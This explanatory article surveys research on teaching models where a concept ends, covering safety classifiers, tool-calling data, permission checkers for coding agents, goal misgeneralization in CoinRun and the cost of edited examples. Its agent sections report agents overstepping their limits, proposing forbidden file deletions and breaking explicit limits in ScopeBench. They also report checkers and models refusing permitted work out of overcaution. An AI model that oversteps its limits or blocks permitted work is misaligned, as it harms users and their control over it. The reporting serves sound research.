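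Some developers use a separate classifier to screen requests or answers, and its training data needs the same kinds of contrast. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on synthetic examples generated from written lists of harmful and harmless categories. Every version was also trained on a fixed set of ordinary harmless text. Adding examples from the harmless categories made the classifiers significantly better, which suggests that ordinary text alone wasn't enough to teach the boundary.

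The filters in these tests targeted harmful chemistry, so the "harmless" categories included both harmless chemistry and harmful requests on other subjects. A request for help with fraud may deserve a refusal, but it is a negative example for a chemistry filter. Including such requests should make the filter less likely to react to malicious wording in general.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open safety filter, gives each harmful topic its own neighbouring harmless categories, whose breadth depends on the topic's risk level. These categories are narrow for chemical or biological weapons but broad for drugs and fraud, because many people have legitimate questions about drugs and fraud. Violence also requires examples of figurative language, which weapons of mass destruction do not. The risk level also determines the mixture of training data, but it doesn't change how the filter responds once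 it is running.

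## Can contrast cases teach a system what its task does and does not include?

Harmful requests share features that a model can learn to recognise, but the limits of an ordinary task are more arbitrary because they depend on what a particular user or developer wants. Researchers have tried to teach these limits by putting contrast cases into written instructions, training data on when to act, and the game levels where agents learn by trial and error.

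### Wrong answers in the instructions

Researchers who hire crowdworkers often show them bad answers as well as good ones. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) collects the instructions given to crowdworkers for 61 language tasks. Each set defined the task and listed things to avoid. On average, a set had 4.9 good examples and 2.2 bad ones.

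The researchers fine-tuned BART, a small language model, on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12, scoring its answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference answers. Removing the bad examples from the instructions raised BART's score from 32 to 35. It raised the score of GPT-3, which they didn't fine-tune, from 24 to 44. Perhaps GPT-3 continued the pattern of the bad answers, while BART had learned during fine-tuning what the label "negative example" meant.

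Stating the limits in words worked better. When the researchers added the list of things to avoid to a one-sentence prompt, BART's average rose from 20 to 25. Its average on tasks that required a small change to a text rose from 34 to 58.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, expanded the collection to 1,616 tasks and trained a model with 3 billion parameters on several versions of the instructions:

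| Contents of the instructions | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Definition | 45.0 |
| Definition, two good examples | 54.3 |
| Definition, four good examples | 53.5 |
| Definition, two good and two bad examples | 54.3 |
| Definition, two good and two bad examples, explanations | 52.6 |

The paper says that negative examples "help a little bit", but the score was 54.3 both with and without them. Adding explanations of what was right or wrong with each example lowered the score.

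These results provide little evidence about near misses. The negative examples were bad answers to inputs that belonged to the task, and none showed an input that the task excluded. They also weren't designed to differ from good answers in only one respect. The models are now obsolete, and Wang and colleagues thought more powerful ones might benefit from bad examples and explanations.

### Stating the rule to a current agent

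There is good evidence that stating the boundary in words works for current agents. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied permission checkers, language models that approve or block an agent's actions so the user doesn't have to. The researchers gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove stale files from a range of experiments. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership.

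The researchers then added a sentence to each request, naming the permitted owner, environment and software component, and asked the checkers to judge the same actions again.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, rule added | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
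| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the checkers did not simply become stricter. The agents had also proposed 143 forbidden actions under the original requests, but when they ran the tasks again with the rule included, they proposed none in 384 runs.

Using a stronger checker model from the same company didn't reduce wrong approvals in Codex or Qwen Code. This is unsurprising because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool output. Contrast cases in training could not have revealed those rules either. At most, they could have taught an agent what users usually want or when to ask.

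The added sentences came from the answer key, so the experiment shows what happens when a user states every relevant limit. Real users would have to think of those limits in advance.

### Questions that only look answerable

A system can also learn to recognise when it lacks the information to do its task. An early example is the SQuAD dataset, where a model answers each question by selecting words from a paragraph. In the first version, every question had an answer in the paragraph, so a model could do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question.

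For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 unanswerable questions for SQuAD 2.0, a new version of the SQuAD dataset. Each question had to be on the topic of a paragraph that contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph says that some later conservation laws met little opposition. The question asks which laws faced significant opposition, and the plausible wrong answer is "later laws".

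They compared these questions with two kinds of automatically made negative examples. The score below measures how closely the best model's answers matched the correct ones, with credit for declining to answer when no answer existed.

| Source of unanswerable questions | Best score |
|---|---|
| Real question paired with another paragraph from the same article | 83.0 |
| Real question with a name, number or other word swapped | 89.6 |
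| Written by people to look answerable | 67.6 |

Models did best on the questions that a program made by swapping one word, even though these were near misses. The program made only a few kinds of change, so a model trained on its questions could probably learn to spot those changes, much as caption-matching models learned to spot edits. People who wrote questions used a wider range of methods, including negation, opposites and conditions that nothing in the paragraph being asked about met.

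The researchers tested each model on the kind of negative it was trained on, so the scores show which kind is hardest to learn, but not which teaches the boundary best. To compare that, they would have needed to train models on each kind and test them all on the same questions. Some of the human-written negatives were also mislabeled, as 7 in a sample of 100 turned out to be answerable.

### Calling a tool, asking or declining

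Many language models can call tools, such as a weather service or a database. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, made training and test data on when a model should do so. They started with questions that a given tool could answer and had a language model write two kinds of near miss:

- It removed one necessary detail from the question, so the right response was to ask the user for it.
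- It wrote a new question on a related subject that the tool couldn't answer, so the right response was to say so. An example is a request for a student's grades when the tool only holds general student records.

A model with 8 billion parameters first learned from existing tool-use data. The researchers then compared two ways of adding the new examples. In one, the model imitated the right responses. In the other, it learned from preference pairs, each containing a right and a wrong response. These error rates are calculated from the published counts:

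| Training | Called a tool that couldn't answer | Called a tool with a detail missing | Failed to make a valid call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data only | 41.5% | 69.5% | 2.6% |
| Imitation of right responses added | 21.8% | 26.7% | 11.7% |
| Preference pairs added | 8.2% | 24.4% | 23.4% |

After imitation training, the model made 709 fewer wrong calls and missed 118 more valid ones, so its boundary became much more precise. Training on preference pairs prevented another 201 wrong calls, but the model missed another 151 valid ones. Most of that second change looks like greater caution.

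Ross and colleagues nevertheless recommend preference training, because it did better on a separate test of valid calls. On that test, the model scored 62.2% with existing data only, 57.5% with imitation training and 62.5% with preference training. The results may differ because the first test measured which of four prewritten responses the model gave the highest probability, and training had made it familiar with the phrasing of some of them. When the models wrote their own responses and GPT-4 Turbo sorted them into the four types, the preference-trained model's lead over the imitation-trained one grew from 3 to 9 points. That score combines all types of error, so it doesn't show how many valid calls the model missed.

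The balance of examples also mattered. During imitation training, the best mixture had two examples of calling a tool for every example of asking or declining. Half of the preference data taught the model to prefer a correct call to a faulty one, which protected its ability to make calls.

It is unclear how much the closeness of the negatives contributed. Ross and colleagues also trained a smaller model on distant negatives, made by pairing tools with unrelated questions. Its score on When2Call improved, but it called tools too rarely. Ross and colleagues did not compare equal numbers of near and distant negatives.

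Close mismatches didn't always make a wrong tool call much more likely. On an older test with mostly obvious mismatches, the model xLAM 7B correctly avoided calling a tool 79.8% of the time. On When2Call's closer mismatches, it avoided a call in 76% of cases, but it correctly said it couldn't answer in only 13%. In the other cases where it avoided a call, it asked a needless question or invented an answer.

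When2Call includes only questions that no model could answer without a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also covers tasks that models can do without one, with 1,080 training tasks and 2,700 test tasks at three levels of difficulty. Most models can usually do the easy tasks unaided, sometimes the medium ones, and almost never the hard ones. In this setting, the correct boundary depends on the model, because a better model needs the tool less often. A developer who reuses an old set of contrast cases may therefore teach a new model to call tools it doesn't need.

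### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, rewards take the place of labelled examples. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end.

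Reaching the coin and going to the end earned the same reward in every training level. Agents typically trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but this variety didn't help because no level separated the two goals. Similarly, a thousand more photographs would not have taught the file agent which temporary files to keep.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the error, and larger shares reduced it further. If these agents also trained on 100,000 levels, 2% would still be about 2,000 contrast cases.

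A level with a moved coin is a contrast case because only the coin's position changes, and running to the end no longer guarantees the reward. It gives weaker evidence than a label, since an agent may touch the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end collected 59.13% of moved coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent may have had this small lead only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. If so, an agent pursuing the wrong goal still earns the reward in more than half of these levels.

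Moving the coin a short distance during training is sometimes enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But small moves failed in another game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese in a region around one corner, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large. This is probably because a mouse that heads for the corner often finds cheese nearby. A contrast case teaches an agent little if pursuing the wrong goal still earns most of the reward.

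Developers can also make better use of rare contrast cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training in which a second program selects levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in levels that distinguish that goal from the right one, so the program tends to select those levels more often. This is similar to hard-negative mining. In one maze game where only 1% of the available levels distinguished the two goals, agents learned the right goal with this method but the wrong one with random selection.

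### Scenarios that separate careful agents from overeager ones

Careful and overeager agents both pass a coding task that only checks whether the work got done. Qu and colleagues built 500 test scenarios to tell such agents apart. For each scenario, they wrote scripts for a cautious, a moderate and an overeager agent. They kept the scenario only if an agent could finish the task without any forbidden action and the cautious script broke fewer rules than the overeager one.

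These scenarios could also supply training data. A careful run and an overeager run of the same scenario would make a good preference pair, since the agent finishes the job in both but oversteps only in the second. But Qu and colleagues used their scenarios to test existing agents, and so did Yang and colleagues, so neither study shows whether training on contrast cases can stop an agent from overreaching.

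Such training might be useful even when users state their limits. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents security tasks with explicit limits, where they could reach the goal only by breaking those limits. Agents broke the limits in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. The researchers regard these rates as an upper bound, because most real tasks have a permitted solution.

### A boundary that stays close to the examples

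Near misses can rule out only the mistakes that somebody thought of. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* presents AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for dealing with the rest, which is to have the learner look for a simple rule that also accepts as few cases as possible.

In the article's example, 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept, and 4, 14 and 28 don't. All of these rules fit:

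| Rule | Numbers accepted from 1 to 99 |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

An ordinary learner would probably choose the first rule because it is the simplest. Yudkowsky's learner would choose the second or third. The fourth is the narrowest, but it only lists the examples, so it can't accept anything new.

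The article's main example is an AI that has to make a burrito. Showing it five burritos and five other objects, labeled as such, doesn't teach it that a burrito must not be poisonous. Adding a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a near miss might not teach it to avoid ricin, and adding one with ricin might not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A conservative learner would avoid all three without these near misses, because none of the five good burritos contained anything like them.

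A conservative learner also refuses valid cases. If the intended concept was "all odd numbers", the second rule wrongly rejects 41 of the 50 odd numbers below 100. A conservative cook that had seen only bean burritos might refuse to make one with fish. Near misses can't correct this error, because the learner already rejects too much. The learner needs hard positives, such as a fish burrito or the number 85, to show how far the concept extends.

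Yudkowsky also suggests that the AI could report an unusual step to the user instead of refusing to take it. The Edinburgh version of Winston's program similarly asked about scenes in its grey area. OpenHands' low rate of overstepping suggests that asking probably works, but frequent questions reduce the benefit of delegating the work.

As a simpler method, one reader of the article proposed training an ordinary classifier with a penalty 100 times larger for wrongly accepting a case than for wrongly rejecting one. This would not be enough in the number example, because the rule "all odd numbers" classifies all seven examples correctly. The penalty would never apply, so it would not favor a narrower rule.

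Another suggestion on Arbital was to consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make the object most likely to count as one. In the number example, a learner that did this would pick 5, which all four rules accept, over 21, which only the first accepts. Yudkowsky replied that this might not be the same as a conservative concept. It also requires a good estimate of how likely each meaning is.

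A third comment on Arbital questions whether conservative concepts need separate work. If developers have a reliable way to check whether something is a burrito, they can reward the AI for passing the check, and it should learn to make objects that clearly qualify. The commenter thinks developers are unlikely to succeed if they have no such check and just hope the AI will extend the concept to new cases as they intended.

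Yudkowsky doesn't claim that a conservative boundary would be safe by itself. A powerful AI that searches for the best option within the boundary might still find a dangerous one that resembles the examples in every respect the rule measures.

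## How are near misses made and labelled, and when do they repay their cost?

Training on near misses requires a supply of them with correct labels. Developers can ask people to edit examples, have a language model do the editing, search existing data, or ask people to write cases that a model gets wrong. These methods find different boundaries and go wrong in different ways:

| Method | Boundary it finds | How it tends to fail |
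|---|---|---|
| People edit examples | The true boundary, as the editors understand it | Editors are slow and repeat the same few changes |
| A language model edits examples until a classifier changes its answer | The classifier's learned boundary | The correct label may not change, or the edit may be large |
| Search through existing data | The learned boundary of the model used for the search | Some results are false negatives, and the most useful case may not exist in the data |
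| People write cases to fool a model | Places where that model's boundary differs from the true one | The cases may suit only that model |

### Editing by hand

In pilot tests by Kaushik and colleagues, workers took about five minutes to edit a film review and four to edit a sentence pair. At that rate, the 1,707 edited reviews in the training set would have taken about 142 hours. The workers earned $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check, and the whole study cost $10,778.

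The researchers also spent four weeks reading every edited review and rejected about 2%, either because the opinion hadn't changed or because the text was spam. They found no acceptable edit for 60 reviews. They kept a sentence pair only if workers had produced a valid version for every label, which meant discarding about 9% of the data.

Gardner and colleagues edited faster, at one to three minutes per item for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. Sentences for the grammar parser took 15 minutes each. The editors were researchers who knew the datasets well. Gardner and colleagues recommend using such experts because it is hard to explain to crowdworkers exactly what a dataset should test. Experts can produce a test set of 1,000 items this way, but a training set of 100,000 would take about 1,700 hours even at one minute per item.

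### Editing with a language model

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues doubted that programs could make near misses, because moving an example across the true boundary usually requires a model that can already do the task. Language models can now do many such tasks. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) tested how reliably their edits change an example's label.

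In their system, iFlip, a language model edits a text and a BERT classifier labels the result. If the classifier doesn't give the target label, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to five times. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced it, or a critique by the language model. The table compares iFlip with a single request for a minimal edit. Llama 3.3 70B did the editing in both cases, and iFlip used critiques as feedback. A similarity of 1 means the edited text has the same embedding as the original.

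| Task | Label changed, one request | Label changed, iFlip | Similarity, one request | Similarity, iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 99.6% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| News topics | 41.6% | 90.0% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Sentence pairs, premise edited | 40.2% | 56.6% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Sentence pairs, hypothesis edited | 53.4% | 68.0% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Film reviews were easy to edit successfully even with one request. On news articles, iFlip more than doubled the success rate, but its edits were much larger. Turning a sports story into a business story may mean rewriting most of it, so the result is hardly a near miss.

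Most of iFlip's advantage seems to come from retrying and stopping at the first success. With a smaller editor, OLMo2-7B, critiques changed the success rate by two percentage points or less on three of the four tasks, compared with retrying without feedback. On the fourth task, editing premises, critiques raised it from 50.8% to 63.8%, but telling the model to focus on randomly chosen words raised it to 67.2%. When the system kept editing after a success, it often undid the successful edit. With confidence feedback, continued editing lowered the success rate on film reviews from 96.4% to 67.7%.

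The extra computation varied a lot between tasks. Llama needed almost no retries for film reviews but an average of 2.75 for premises. Critiques were the slowest form of feedback. With OLMo2-7B, they took between 1.3 and 5.7 times as long as confidence scores, and for hypotheses they raised the total time from about 0.9 to 5.3 hours.

These success rates measure how often BERT's answer changed, not how often the correct label changed. iFlip counts a failure and keeps editing if an edit makes a hypothesis contradict its premise but BERT doesn't label it a contradiction, and it counts a success if adding "not" changes BERT's answer to contradiction without creating one. When Wang and colleagues used a different classifier, RoBERTa, to evaluate Llama's edits, the success rate fell from 99.6% to 94.2% on film reviews and from 90.0% to 78.2% on news. Some of the edits had therefore changed BERT's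 answer but not RoBERTa's.

A better test is whether the edits are useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on the original data plus either human edits or OLMo2-7B's edits, then tested them on human-edited examples. The last column covers iFlip's six types of feedback.

| Task | No edits | Human edits | iFlip edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50.1% | 91.3% | 71.1–90.9% |
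| Sentence pairs, premise edited | 33.4% | 50.9% | 27.0–33.0% |
| Sentence pairs, hypothesis edited | 33.9% | 57.0% | 33.8–36.9% |

The paper describes the advantage of human edits as marginal. That is fair for the best film-review edits, but on sentence pairs, where guessing gives about 33% accuracy, iFlip's edits taught the classifier almost nothing. A high success rate also didn't guarantee useful edits. Critiques changed BERT's answer on 98.4% of film reviews, but training on those edits gave only 72.0% accuracy. One of the methods that listed influential words changed the answer slightly less often (96.8%), and training on its edits gave 90.9%.

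### Searching for cases and writing cases to fool a model

Searching existing data for near misses avoids the work of writing them. In a common method called uncertainty sampling, a model picks the unlabelled examples it is least sure about, and people label them. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes a classifier that learned to tell baseball articles from hockey articles. After 30 labels, it reached 81.0% accuracy with uncertainty sampling and 73.0% with random selection.

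The examples a model is uncertain about lie near the boundary it has learned, which may be far from the true one. Suppose an agent has learned to delete everything in the temporary folder. It will be as confident about deleting a file in use as about deleting an old cache, so a search for uncertain cases will probably never find the file in use. A search for close negatives does find cases near the true boundary, but many of them are unlabelled positives, as happened with search passages.

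People who try to fool a model can find its confident mistakes. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, asked crowdworkers to change the answer to a yes/no question about a passage by adding or removing at most four terms in the question. The workers kept writing versions until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the correct answer. RoBERTa scored 86.1% on ordinary questions and 68.7% on the resulting set. People scored 89.0% and 89.4%, so the new questions were no harder for them.

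Such cases may depend on one model's quirks, as HellaSwag's machine-written endings did. This seems to have affected the yes/no questions less, since RoBERTa scored 71.1% on edited questions that experts had written without a model's help, only slightly higher than on the crowdworkers' questions.

### Why labels are least reliable near the boundary

Annotators never agree exactly on where a concept ends. Suppose a user wants to delete files older than a week but tells the annotators only to mark "old" files. Each annotator has a personal cut-off, and these are normally distributed around seven days with a standard deviation of two days. The chance of a wrong label then depends on the file's age:

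| Age of file | One annotator wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 7 days | 50% | 50% |
| 9 days | 16% | 7% |
| 11 days | 2% | 0.2% |

Adding annotators helps with the nine-day file but not with the one right at the boundary. If the annotators share a misunderstanding, such as thinking "old" means a month, a majority vote doesn't help with any of these files.

Eric Baum and Kevin Lang ran into this problem in 1992. Baum had devised a way to train a neural network by letting the program choose inputs and ask for their labels. The method worked well on artificial problems in their earlier paper, *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. They then tried it on handwritten digits, with people supplying the labels.

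*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People gave very inconsistent answers, and the attempt failed. According to Settles, many of the images contained no recognisable symbol. Partly for this reason, researchers turned to selecting real examples, which make sense to the people who label them.

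The blur was close to the boundary in the quality that people had to judge. Many near misses are close only in other respects. A file in use may share its name, folder and age with a stale cache, but whether a program is using it is a plain fact, so its label is reliable. The edited yes/no questions could often be labelled reliably too, because changing a word or two gave them a clear new answer. The researchers also removed questions on which annotators disagreed, which helps explain why people scored so well on the rest.

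Disagreement over labels persists when the judgement is a matter of degree. Choi and colleagues used a language model to relabel search passages, and its labels often differed from people's because a passage can be partly relevant to a question.

Angluin and colleagues propose letting the person who labels examples answer "I don't know". The learner may then classify those examples either way. They argue that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, the program's choice doesn't matter. They prove that a program can still learn some kinds of rule efficiently, including rules that require all of certain features. They also prove that if a program can learn a class of rules efficiently despite wrong answers, a program can also learn it efficiently when "I don't know" replaces those answers. In both cases, the program must also be able to submit a complete rule and receive a counterexample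 if it is wrong. An annotator who is unsure should therefore say so instead of guessing. But for an agent that deletes files, an arbitrary choice in unclear cases may do harm, and it would be safer to keep the file or ask the user.

An experiment can sometimes replace the annotator. Settles describes a laboratory robot that chose combinations of yeast mutants and growth media, then observed whether the yeast thrived. It could test any combination because it didn't depend on human judgement. Its materials cost a third as much as they would have if it had run the cheapest experiments first, and a hundredth as much as if it had chosen experiments at random. A developer could similarly label some of the file agent's near misses by deleting each file on a copy of the laptop and checking whether any program fails.

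### Where human teachers start

When people choose their own examples, they rarely begin at the boundary. In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a humanlike robot which objects it could pick up with one hand. Each person arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labelled each one. They then taught the robot by holding up as few of the photographs as they thought necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze, but the teachers didn't know that it wasn't learning anything.

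Twenty people started with the most graspable object available, six with the least graspable, and five with some other object. Nobody started near their own boundary, and most said afterwards that they had wanted to begin with clear examples.

The researchers classed 14 people as starting at the extremes and working towards the boundary, and 12 of them began with one example of each kind. Another 14 moved along the scale in one direction. The other three, who showed only graspable objects, were all in the group that could explain their choices in ordinary language, so they may have felt that stating the rule made negative examples unnecessary. People used about eight cards on average, although two would be enough for a learner that knew it was looking for a cut-off on this scale.

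A robot might not know that, and could think that colour or weight was what mattered. Khan and colleagues show that starting with clear cases then makes sense. In their model, every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the true rule is a cut-off at ½ on one of them. The teacher shows a positive example at *a* and a negative one at *b*. The learner picks at random from all the single-feature cut-offs that fit both. If *c* is the total difference between the two examples on the irrelevant features, the expected error is

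R = [(½ − *b*)² + (*a* − ½)² + *c*] / [2(*a* − *b* + *c*)]

With nine irrelevant features that vary at random, *c* is 3 on average. The table compares that case with one in which the two examples match on every irrelevant feature:

| Examples shown | Error if irrelevant features match (*c* = 0) | Error if they differ (*c* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Far apart (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) | 25% | 44% |
| Close to the boundary (*a* = 0.51, *b* = 0.49) | 0.5% | 49.7% |

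When the two examples in a pair also differ in irrelevant features, the pair close to the boundary is almost useless, because the tiny relevant difference is lost among the others. The distant pair is slightly better because its relevant difference is larger. When the irrelevant features match, a learner can infer the rule almost perfectly from the close pair.

This is why a near miss should differ from a positive example in only one respect. The people in the experiment had to choose from photographs of real objects, which differ in many ways, so they had good reason to start with clear cases. Someone editing an example can keep everything else the same, which makes a close pair the better choice. Searching existing data is more like choosing photographs, because the closest negative available may still differ from the positive example in several irrelevant ways.

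### What an edit is worth

Changing a question usually takes less work than writing one, so the same money can buy more edited questions than new ones. Khashabi and colleagues tested whether this makes up for the lack of variety among edits. They fixed the budget and varied *r*, the price of an edit divided by the price of a new question. If each group contains one new question and *c* − 1 edits of it, the number of groups *C* that a budget *b* can buy is

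*C* = *b* / (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*)

where *b* is measured in new questions. (This *c* is the size of a group and has nothing to do with the *c* in the teaching model.)

Khashabi and colleagues paid about $0.20 per edited question and estimated that a new one might cost $0.60. With a budget of $900, a developer could buy 1,500 new questions and no edits, or groups of four:

| Price of an edit | *r* | New questions | Edits | Total |
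|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 1 | 375 | 1,125 | 1,500 |
| $0.36 | 0.6 | 536 | 1,607 | 2,143 |
| $0.20 | 0.33 | 750 | 2,250 | 3,000 |

They trained RoBERTa on datasets built to this budget and compared the results with training on new questions alone. At a ratio of 0.33, groups of four raised accuracy by about 10% on expert-edited questions and 5% on questions from another dataset. At 0.6, the gains were 9% and 4.5% according to the paper's abstract, but 3–5% according to the caption of the graph of accuracy against price. The test sets contained only 339 and 260 questions, so a gain of 4.5 percentage points on the second would be about 12 questions.

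When edits cost as much as new questions, they had no clear advantage. With 3,700 questions in total, the number of edits per group made no difference on two of the three test sets. An edit was therefore about as useful as a new question, and when edits cost less, the gains came from having more questions. This makes edits useful when new examples are hard to get, for instance in a language with little written material.

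Edits worked less well with more data. When Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on their full set of about 9,700 questions, most of them edits, it scored 78.6% on ordinary questions. Training on the original dataset, which is about the same size, gave 86.1%. The edited set also gave a slightly lower score on expert-edited questions (69.3% against 71.1%) but a higher one on questions from the other dataset (76.5% against 70.3%). Training on both sets together gave 85.5% on ordinary questions, 76.4% on expert-edited questions and 78.8% on questions from the other dataset. Although combining the sets doubled the amount of data, the results suggest that adding edits to a large ordinary dataset is safer than replacing it.

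The price ratio can also be much higher than 1. People post film reviews with star ratings for free, so a labelled review costs a developer almost nothing, while an edited one takes five minutes of paid work. Edits are then worth buying only if a model learns something from them that it wouldn't learn from thousands of free reviews. This was true of the film reviews, because the genre words were just as misleading in 19,000 reviews as in 1,700.

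### How much data there is already

The value of examples near the boundary also depends on how much the learner already knows. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explain this with a model in which the data consists of an easy region and a hard one, and the learner treats them separately. Let *p* be the share of cases in the easy region, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> the amounts of training data from the two regions, and *α* a number that measures how slowly the learner improves on the hard one. The total error is

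*p* E(*m*<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − *p*) E(*α* *m*<sub>2</sub>)

where E is a function that falls as data increases. In one of their examples, E(*m*) = e<sup>−*m*</sup>, *p* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.1. If the learner starts with a random sample of size *m*, the rate at which further data reduces the error is:

| Data so far (*m*) | More easy examples | More hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.359 | 0.020 |
| 4.7 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
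| 8 | 0.001 | 0.017 |

(The units of *m* are arbitrary, so 4.7 does not mean about five examples.) Easy examples are much more useful at first because they cover most cases and the learner improves quickly on them. Once the learner has mastered the easy examples, almost all the remaining error is in the hard region.

For real images, Hacohen and colleagues used typicality as a stand-in for easiness. Their method sorts unlabelled images into clusters and asks for the label of the most typical image in each. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ten labels chosen this way gave 93.2% accuracy, which they report as 39.4% better than ten random labels. The learner also trained on the unlabelled images. With many labels, choosing images the learner was unsure about worked better than choosing typical ones.

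Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found the same reversal when they removed examples from an existing dataset. They briefly trained a perceptron, which learns a flat boundary, and measured how far each example lay on the correct side of that boundary. They then trained a new perceptron on only the closest or only the furthest examples. Keeping the closest worked much better than keeping a random selection when the original dataset was large relative to the number of parameters. With a small dataset, the closest examples were worse than a random selection, and the furthest were the better choice. An image network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

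Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples give a rough idea of the boundary, while hard ones supply the detail. A learner trained only on hard examples can overfit to that detail. Keeping only the hardest cases may be a mistake even when data is plentiful. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selecting examples by a score is generally unsuitable when it keeps 30% of the data or less.

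These results seem to conflict with the experiments on edited text, where contrast data often helped most when there were few examples. In the distillation study by Hamman and colleagues, pairs gave their largest gains with eight examples. Joshi and He's edits lost their advantage over ordinary data after about 2,000 examples.

There are several likely reasons for the difference. Sorscher's hard examples had no matching partners, whereas an edited pair holds the irrelevant features fixed, and the teaching model above shows how much that can matter. Half the examples in a set of pairs are seed examples, many of them typical cases. The language models had already learned a lot from ordinary text before they saw any pairs, so giving them eight examples is not like giving eight to an untrained network. The later decline seems to come mainly from editors repeating themselves, which would happen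 even if examples near the boundary stayed useful.

The *COFFEQA* experiments on language models separate the effect of being close to the boundary from the effect of being paired. With 100 unpaired examples, the student model learned more from clear-cut examples than from uncertain ones, which matches the results for images when labels are scarce. The experiments didn't test whether uncertain examples work better with much more data.

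Nobody can predict how many examples a new task needs before hard cases become more useful than easy ones. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) describes SelectAL, a method that runs a small test on the available data to decide whether to label hard or easy examples next. On images, SelectAL made the same decisions when the test used different selection strategies. A developer could run a similar test by training one copy of a model on a few dozen edited pairs and another on ordinary examples that cost the same, then comparing the two copies' errors on both sides of the boundary.
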